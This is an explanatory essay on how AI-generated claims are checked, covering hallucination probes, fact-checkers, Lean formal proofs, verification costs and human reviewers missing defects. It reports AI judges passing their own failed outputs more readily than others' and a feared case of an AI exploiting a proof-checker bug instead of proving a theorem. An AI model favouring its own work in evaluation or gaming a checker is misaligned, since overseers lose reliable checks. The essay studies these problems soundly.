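Finally, a probe needs a test on material unlike its training data, because it is hard to predict whether it will work on a new kind of question. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) used trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. When training and test questions came from the same set, linear probes had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.82 in eight of nine tests on Qwen models. When the researchers trained a probe on two of the sets and tested it on the third, this time with a Gemma model, its AUC was only 0.51 to 0.57. But the linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained to find invented entities had an AUC of 0.86 on mathematics problems, possibly because its training text covered many more subjects.

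As with any known-answer test, the result is uncertain when there are few cases. If a probe flags 72% of invented entities and wrongly flags 10 of 100 true claims, the estimated likelihood ratio of a flag is 7.2. But the real false-alarm rate could easily be 16%, which would lower the ratio to 4.5.

### Who can use a probe?

Developers can read the hidden states of their own models, and so can anyone who runs a model whose weights are published, such as Llama, Gemma or Qwen. Training a probe takes relatively little work. Obeso and colleagues needed only 2,000 labeled long answers per model to get AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on three of the models they tested, and a trained linear probe adds almost no computation when the model runs. Tracing a mechanism takes much more work. In 2025, people at Anthropic needed a few hours to understand what their method showed, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

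Users of closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT usually see only the model's text, so they depend on the developer to run a probe and report its results. To judge how much to trust a warning, they would need to know how well the probe performed on claims like the ones they are checking.

They can also paste an answer into an open model that has a probe. Obeso and colleagues found that probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUC when applied to text from another model. But the probe reads the open model's hidden states, not those of the model that made the claim, so its result is more like a second opinion than a diagnostic. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because those models stated true facts that the smaller ones had not learned. A probe on a small open model may therefore wrongly flag obscure but correct details in a stronger model's answer.

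## If an AI system checks AI output, how is the checker itself checked?

A probe is one kind of checker, but most automated checking of AI text relies on a second language model that reads the first one's claims. The second model also makes mistakes. A third model could check the second, but someone would then have to check the third. In the 1970s, Harry Collins, the sociologist who questioned calibration with substitute signals, described a similar problem among physicists, which he later named the experimenter's regress.

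### The experimenter's regress

Collins studied the dispute over gravitational waves, which Joseph Weber reported detecting with large aluminum bars but six other groups failed to find. *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010) puts Weber's reported detection rate at about a thousand times what general relativity predicted. Either his detectors or the other groups' were faulty.

In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) explains why repeating the experiment could not settle this by itself. Running such a detector takes skills that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable sign that someone has run it properly is that it gives the right result. But physicists were using the detectors to find out what the right result was.

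Some devices don't raise this problem. In a joint 2016 chapter, Franklin and Collins discuss a scientist who had great trouble building a certain kind of laser, despite experience and expert contacts. But nobody argued about whether the laser worked, because a working one could vaporize concrete.

Franklin thinks physicists had other good reasons to reject Weber's waves besides the calibration pulses that Weber's method missed. Weber admitted to a programming error that had produced false coincidences between two detectors, and he had also reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart. He argued that real waves came in longer pulses than his critics expected, but the physicist Ronald Drever had already looked for longer pulses and found none.

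Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, notes that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept artificial pulses as a substitute for gravitational waves. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, gives the physicist Richard Garwin much of the credit for ending the dispute. Others had hedged, since finding no waves could also mean that they lacked skill. Garwin published the first unhedged rejection, and others seemed to follow. Collins denies that he ever called the critics irrational. By 2016, the two scholars disagreed more about how to write history than about deep principles.

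Collins is right that a determined opponent can reject any calibration. But it was reasonable to doubt Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, because he needed a separate excuse for each failed test.

### How an automated fact-checker works

*ElementCheck* (2026) lists three usual stages of automated fact-checking: extracting claims, retrieving evidence and predicting a verdict. For a long text, the checker then combines the verdicts into a score:

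1. Split. A model divides the text into short claims. "She won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911" becomes two claims, with "Marie Curie" in place of "she".
2. Retrieve. A program searches the web or a collection of documents for passages about each claim.
3. Judge. A model reads the claim and the passages and decides whether they support it.
4. Add up. The program reports the share of claims that have support.

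Each step can go wrong. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that if the first step, splitting the text into claims, alters one of them, a false statement can score as true. Suppose a text dates a treaty to 1892 and the splitting model writes 1887, the correct year. The checker will then approve a claim that the text never made.

Such changes seem to be rare. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had split from 15 answers. They found one factual error and 13 claims that made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a checker for veterinary answers, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages. In five of these, the meaning had changed slightly, and correcting all 11 made little difference to the scores.

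Retrieval and judging cause more trouble. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkers on 621 sentences from AI-written research reports. "Unsupported" here includes claims that the evidence contradicts or leaves open. The last three columns are estimates from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Checker | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims flagged | Strength of a pass | Strength of a flag |
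|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 41% | 80% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-Researcher | 99% | 22% | 1.3 | 20 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 88% | 76% | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 92% | 80% | 4.6 | 10 |

SAFE reads short extracts from search results. Checkers of this kind often flag a claim just because they found nothing about it, so a flag from SAFE is very weak evidence that the claim is false. GPT-Researcher tends to make the opposite mistake and accept a page as support just because it is on the right topic. DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built, summarizes whole documents and then searches them for specific details.

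DeepFact-Eval's lead may be somewhat exaggerated, because the program also suggested corrections to the answer key. Human experts decided which corrections to accept, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such updates can gradually fit a test to the tendencies of the program that suggests them.

### Models that judge their own output

A model may also be too lenient when it judges its own text. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this on tasks where an ordinary program can determine the right verdict, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They looked only at outputs that had failed and calculated

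self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that a judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. On the coding tasks, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest Qwen model had a ratio of 0.8, which is not clearly different from 1.

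Despite its ratio of 20, GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12 judges on code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. But when it wrongly passed code, the code was disproportionately its own. This could be partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of four groups and to 0 in the easiest group. On simpler tasks that tested whether models follow instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

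These experiments concern code and instructions rather than facts, but they are a good reason not to let a model be the only checker of its own claims. A majority vote of five judges from different companies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

To measure this bias, researchers need a standard that is better than the judge, such as scores from people. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that without one, a judge can look biased just because it writes better than its rivals. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own responses with separate "gold judgments" of the same responses. For medical conversations, where a program can't check whether a response is right, Pombal and colleagues used a vote of five models as the standard. By that standard, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of about 4 points out of 100, but this estimate depends on the vote being accurate.

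### How a blind spot affects the result

Suppose a text contains 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and a checker flags 90% of the false claims and passes 90% of the true ones. It flags 90 false claims and 90 true ones, so half of its flags are wrong. If the checker tends to make the same errors as the model that wrote the text, it might catch only 40 of the false claims and miss the other 60.

| | Catches 90% of false claims | Catches 40% of false claims |
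|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 90 | 40 |
| True claims flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Claims passed | 820 | 870 |
| False claims among those passed | 10 (1.2%) | 60 (6.9%) |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 9 | 1.5 |

Before checking, 10% of the claims were false. Among the claims that pass, the first checker reduces this to 1.2%, and the second only to 6.9%. But the user sees only the flags, so the text looks better with the second checker, even though it is the worse one, because it produces 130 flags instead of 180.

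A user who knows how well a checker performs can correct the total:

share of false claims = (share flagged − share of true claims flagged) / (share of false claims caught − share of true claims flagged)

For the first checker, this gives (18% − 10%)/(90% − 10%) = 10%, which is right. But if the user has the second checker and thinks it catches 90% of false claims, the formula gives (13% − 10%)/(90% − 10%), or about 4%, although 10% of the claims are false. The user can't discover this error from the checker's verdicts and has to measure the catch rate in some other way.

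### Audits that rely on language models

Researchers who count AI errors often use AI to count them. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter out references that were not academic works. Naser used GPT-4.1-mini with web search to test the procedure that separated real citations from invented ones. Of 75 citations the procedure had labeled as invented, the model classified eight (10.7%) as real. Even if all the model's classifications were right, the sample was so small that the share of real citations among all those labeled as invented could easily be anywhere from 5% to 20%.

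A verdict that a citation is real is easier to check than a verdict that it is invented. A model that finds the work can give a link that anyone can open, but when it finds nothing, the search may have failed. Zhao and colleagues allow for such failures by using a baseline from before ChatGPT.

The answer keys used to test fact-checkers also contain errors. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, combined examples from 14 public test sets. They first discarded about 42% of the examples, because a model judged the statements ambiguous or impossible to verify on their own. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't make clear what "this" refers to. After further filtering and balancing, they looked for wrong labels in the 1,749 examples that they kept:

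1. Four models judged every example.
2. Where at least one model disagreed with the human label, three AI judges assessed the model's reasoning.
3. People rechecked the 344 examples in which all three judges approved of the reasoning.

Of the 1,749 examples, 117 (6.7%) had wrong labels and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. After the labels were corrected and the ambiguous examples removed, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth place among nine models.

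The 6.7% is probably too low, because no person rechecked wrong labels that all four models agreed with. Seo, Han and colleagues could have rechecked a random sample of the other 1,405 examples to estimate how many errors they had missed. Two wrong labels in a sample of 100, for instance, would have suggested about 28 among the 1,405.

### Labels from people

A user can measure a checker's performance by labeling a random sample of claims by hand. The sample has to include claims that the checker passed, since those contain the errors it missed. Suppose someone examines 100 of the claims that passed in the example above and finds them all true. The checker is then very unlikely to be the one that catches only 40% of false claims, because 100 claims passed by that checker would all be true less than one time in a thousand.

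This works only if the person's labels are accurate. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to judge claims in AI-written reports on their own subjects, and hid 143 claims with known answers among them. The specialists got 60.8% of these right. Since 120 of the 143 were unsupported, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Only 23 were supported, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes were unsupported claims that they accepted.

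The specialists did much better as auditors. When a checking program's verdict differed from a specialist's label, the specialist saw the program's evidence and decided whether to change the label. After three rounds with increasingly strong programs, the specialists had labeled 90.9% of the hidden claims correctly.

In the first round, the specialists corrected 32 wrong labels where the program was right, and changed only four correct labels to wrong ones. But they corrected none of the 16 claims that both the specialist and the program had got wrong. An audit that looks only at disagreements is likely to miss such shared errors. A random sample includes these claims, but the person labeling them still needs better evidence than before to notice the mistake.

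### Planted errors

Planted errors avoid some of this difficulty. Someone who changes a correct date from 1887 to 1892 knows that the new claim is false, whatever the checker concludes. Physicists have tested gravitational wave detectors in much the same way. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly added a fake signal to their detectors. The analysts found it and estimated that noise would produce a similar signal only once in 7,000 years. They had written a paper announcing a discovery by the time the collaborations revealed, in March 2011, that the signal was fake.

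The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* explains that the software that added the signal had two bugs. Because of these, the analysts at first seemed to have got some details wrong, including the signal's position in the sky. Once the physicists allowed for the bugs, the analysis gave the right answers. People who plant errors in a text also need to check their own work, since a careless edit can leave a claim true.

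Collins's doubt about artificial signals also has a partial answer at LIGO, where physicists can simulate a gravitational wave by pushing a mirror with laser light. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, acknowledge that the detector responds slightly differently to a push than to a real wave, but the difference is well understood and matters only at high frequencies. Collins maintains that even the interpretation of the fake signals remained unsettled, because the analysis relied on procedures that nobody could prove valid. Yet when LIGO detected a real signal on Monday, 14 September 2015, he was convinced by Thursday morning.

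There is no comparable theory of how planted errors differ from a language model's own errors. Huang and colleagues based their planted errors on failures they had seen in real reports, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out a qualification. That makes the test more realistic, but the model that wrote the report may still make other errors that a similar model would not notice. A checker could, for example, catch 90% of the planted errors and only 40% of the writer's own. Planting errors therefore ends the regress only for the planted errors, and it remains an open question whether the other errors are similar enough for the test result to apply to them.

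Questions with known answers are still a good way to expose a badly broken checker. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on answers from small models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three, including an AI judge, tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones, which could be detected only because the correct answers were known. This result is weak evidence about today's best checkers.

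### Outside evidence and mechanical checks

Adding another AI judge can help, but that judge also needs to be checked. When Huang and colleagues had programs audit each other, the results were more accurate than those of the audited program alone. But a strong program auditing a weak one did about as well as a weak one auditing a strong one, which suggests that the evidence the programs had found limited their accuracy. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that a judge with no independent information adds no evidence.

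A checker with retrieval brings in outside information, but a model still has to choose and interpret the documents. The chain of checkers ends when a person can open the document and see whether it supports the claim, provided the document is reliable. It also ends when the claim has an obvious consequence. If a model claims that tightening a certain valve will stop a leak, the user can tighten it and see whether the leak stops.

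Mechanical checks can also end the regress, but for a narrower range of claims. How convincing a text is doesn't affect the results of a comma-counting program or a proof assistant. Like LIGO's injection software, these programs can have bugs, but people can inspect the code and test it on simple cases. The bugs are also unlikely to match a language model's blind spots.

A mechanical check tests only what someone wrote it to test. A program meant to sort names alphabetically may put "Émile" after "Zoe" and still pass every test because none of the test names had an accent. If a language model wrote both the program and the tests, it may have overlooked accents in both, so a person has to decide whether the tests cover what matters.

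## When does checking a claim cost more than it is worth?

Mechanical checks usually take little effort, but they work for only a small part of what language models write. They suit answers that are harder to find than to check. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication. A paragraph of history is harder to check than to write. A model can write in seconds that a town council voted 7 to 4 for a new bridge in 1893, over the mayor's objections, but a reader may need hours in an archive to find the council's minutes. Although one wrong detail is enough to reject the paragraph, a reader who wants to confirm it has to check every detail.

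In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write misleading news articles, then estimated what it cost to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 check them with web search. On average, an article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for those by Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly because the cost of writing varied. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article. Even 22 cents is cheap, but this checker could search only public web pages, so it could not settle claims that require an expert or unpublished data.

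Claims fall into roughly four groups by what it takes to check them:

| Kind of check | Example | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | The factors of a number, a formal proof | Seconds to hours of computing |
| Lookup | A birthday, a quotation | Minutes, if the source is online |
| Expert reading | A legal argument, an ordinary mathematical proof | Hours to months of a specialist's time |
| New observation | The effect of an untested drug | Months or years, if anyone can do it at all |

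A claim can move from one group to another. Once someone has measured and published a compound's melting point, others can look it up. Translating a mathematical proof into a formal language replaces most of the expert reading with a mechanical check.

### A proof of 17 million lines

A formal proof spells out every step in terms of basic rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand. Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the work on the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

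On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written for the proof assistant Lean. Someone who read a line a second without a break would need more than six months to finish it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads, and that another took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct because it met four conditions:

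1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid at every step.

Programs can do nearly all the work of checking the last three conditions, though they may need a large computer. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard ran out of memory trying to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. Checking the first condition requires people who understand both the mathematics and Lean.

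### What people still have to check

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short. It concerns a function ζ (zeta) of complex numbers, and in ordinary notation it reads:

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

It can be this short because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contains a definition of ζ. Experts have carefully vetted the statement.

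A small slip can change what a formal statement means. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a plausible but false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. It is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this slip because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone added the condition a < 0, no natural number would meet it, and Lean would accept a very short proof of a statement that applies to nothing.

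Some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom Math recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition described the wrong group, the right group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false, so the proof is good evidence against that error. But a definition that let in too many groups could go unnoticed, because the theorem would be weaker and still provable.

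Lean code can also prove something other than a paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with such code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

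Bugs in the checking program are a smaller worry. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people feared that an AI would exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one do so unasked. Lean's developers now recommend running several checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that a bug could still remain in the compiler that builds con-leche. For this reason, con-leche also has a version in another programming language, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed both versions, which is independent confirmation in Hacking's sense.

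Mathematical results can take a lot of work to check, even with help from language models. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes using language models to find a counterexample in the theory of AdaBoost, a machine learning method. The models took 12.5 hours in total to respond to 21 verification prompts. Asking the models to criticize the solution reduced false claims of correctness but did not catch every error, so experts still had to do much of the checking.

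### More papers than reviewers can read

Scientific conferences rely mostly on expert reading. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in 2025 and again in 2026. For 2027, STOC's public list shows 1,665. If the 99 members of the program committee split these equally, each would get about 17 papers, compared with about 8 when there were 800 submissions.

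The committee blames AI tools, which let people write papers on important problems without understanding them. The list doesn't show how many of the extra papers were written this way, but other conferences have grown too. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

STOC responded with new rules. Authors may submit at most five papers, which are public and carry their names, and an author has to explain each one in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. Authors and reviewers may use language models but should disclose how. Most of these rules discourage authors from submitting papers they don't understand. Without them, an author can produce a paper with little effort and leave the harder work of checking it to the reviewers.

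The video gives reviewers a test that takes fairly little effort, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. But the video tests the author's understanding rather than the theorem, so an author can give a clear talk on a false theorem or fail to explain a correct proof that a model found. Good talks also matter to STOC because researchers attend partly to learn about each other's work. Submissions doubled despite the rules, though there might have been even more without them.

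### A rule for one claim

For a single claim, the basic rule is to check it if:

chance of error × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose a false claim would cost the user $1,000 and a check costs $20. At an error rate of 5%, the expected loss is $50, so the check is worth its cost. At 1%, the expected loss is only $10, so it isn't. The break-even error rate is 20/1,000, or 2%.

This rule assumes that a check catches every error and that correcting one is free. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, assume neither. In their model, a worker who finds an error does the task again, which takes effort and may fail. In simplified form, checking pays if:

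chance of error × chance of catching it × (loss × chance that redoing works − cost of redoing) > cost of checking

Suppose the error rate is 5%, and redoing the task costs $100 and works 90% of the time. A check that catches 80% of errors is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × ($900 − $100) = $32, which is still more than the $20 it costs. A check that catches only 40% is worth $16, which is less than its cost.

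The person who decides whether to check may also bear only part of the loss, like the authors who leave checking to reviewers. In one of the paper's examples, a worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and an AI 65% of the time. Success instead of failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. If the worker is poor at spotting the AI's errors, checking is not worth the effort, so the worker either does the task or hands it over unchecked. The worker's extra 10 percentage points of success are worth 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 units to the worker. If doing the task takes even slightly more effort than that, the worker hands it over and the success rate drops to 65%. The employer then loses 0.1 × 26 = 2.6 units, far more than the employer saves on the worker's effort. A tiny difference between two workers can therefore have a large effect on the quality of their work.

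### Choosing which claims to check

A cheap test can show which claims are worth an expensive one. In the example above, a $20 check isn't worth its price at an error rate of 1%. But suppose the user first repeats each question, and a changed answer has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of an error. A claim whose answer changes then has about a 4% chance of being false, which is high enough to justify the $20 check.

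If there are many similar claims, the user can check a random sample to decide whether to check the rest. Suppose a model has extracted 5,000 entries from a company's records, and the costs are as before. Checking them all would cost $100,000. Checking 149 costs $2,980, and if all 149 are correct, the user can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, the level below which further checking costs more than it saves. If eight of them are wrong, the rate is probably around 5%, and it makes sense to check the rest.

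Checking a sample leaves any errors outside it uncorrected. At an error rate of 1%, about 49 of the 4,851 unchecked entries would be wrong. These errors would cost the user about $49,000, but checking all the remaining entries to find them would cost about $97,000.

The claims that matter most in an argument are the ones its conclusion depends on. Suppose a report makes ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, but its conclusion needs only three of them. There is about a 60% chance that all ten are true, and about an 86% chance that those three are. At $20 per claim, checking the three costs $60 instead of $200 for all ten. The user can find them by asking, for each claim, whether the conclusion would still hold if that claim were false. The same test applies to unstated assumptions, such as that two prices are in the same currency.

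### Does using the model save time at all?

If a task requires a full review, the time for that review limits how much a model can help. *GDPval* (2025), a test on professional tasks, estimates savings for experts who try a model, review its output and do the task themselves if the output isn't good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reworks the figures for GPT-5. An expert needs 404 minutes for a task on average and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to write one. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert accepts only that share and redoes the rest from scratch, then:

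average time = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

This is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. If every draft were acceptable, the average would be 113.5 minutes, or 3.56 times as fast. Even a model that wrote perfect drafts instantly could not make the work more than 3.7 times as fast unless the review itself got faster. When rejected drafts are useless, the model saves time only if the expert accepts more than 113.5/404, or 28%, of them. (These figures use the time that graders took, which may differ from the time a careful review takes at work.)

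*Counting the Bandages* also lists a 2025 trial by the research group METR, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without. The uncertainty was large, from 2% to 39%, and the tools have improved a lot since.

Surveys suggest that AI still saves most users time, although checking and correcting its output takes up much of what they save. Workday, a business software company, surveyed 3,200 employees in November 2025. Quartz reports that 85% said AI saved them one to seven hours a week, but about 37% of the saved time went into correcting, clarifying or rewriting its output. On these figures, someone who saves seven hours keeps about four and a half. In another survey, covered by the Miami Herald, most employees spent over six hours a week looking after chatbots, which seems to include finding the right files for them. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates.

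### When errors become rare

*Counting the Bandages* points out that the GDPval estimates assume a perfect review. Real reviewers miss errors, partly because an AI's good and bad work can look alike. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), a cognitive engineer compares reviewing AI work to supervising a very fast intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice.

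Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check such work. They gave 36 programmers six tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a silent defect that the tests missed in two. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairs, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking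 would have been enough.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

This experiment did not test rare errors, since two thirds of the tasks had a defect, but research on monitoring suggests the same conclusion. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes the finding that people watching for a signal are more likely to miss it as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events, where their oversight matters most.

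A better model can make checking much less valuable. Suppose an error costs $1,000 and correcting it is free. If 5% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches half of those, reviewing an output saves $25 on average. If the error rate falls to 1% and the reviewer then catches only a tenth of the errors, it saves $1. The user is still better off, because the share of outputs with an undetected error falls from 2.5% to 0.9%. But a $20 review, which used to be worth doing, now costs $19 more than it saves on average.

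Reviewing fewer outputs more thoroughly may help, and planting errors among them may too. If 1% of outputs contain an error, planting four errors for every real one raises that share to about 5%. It is uncertain whether this would keep reviewers alert. The failures that made the programmers more careful were obvious, and the effect may have worn off after a single correct task.
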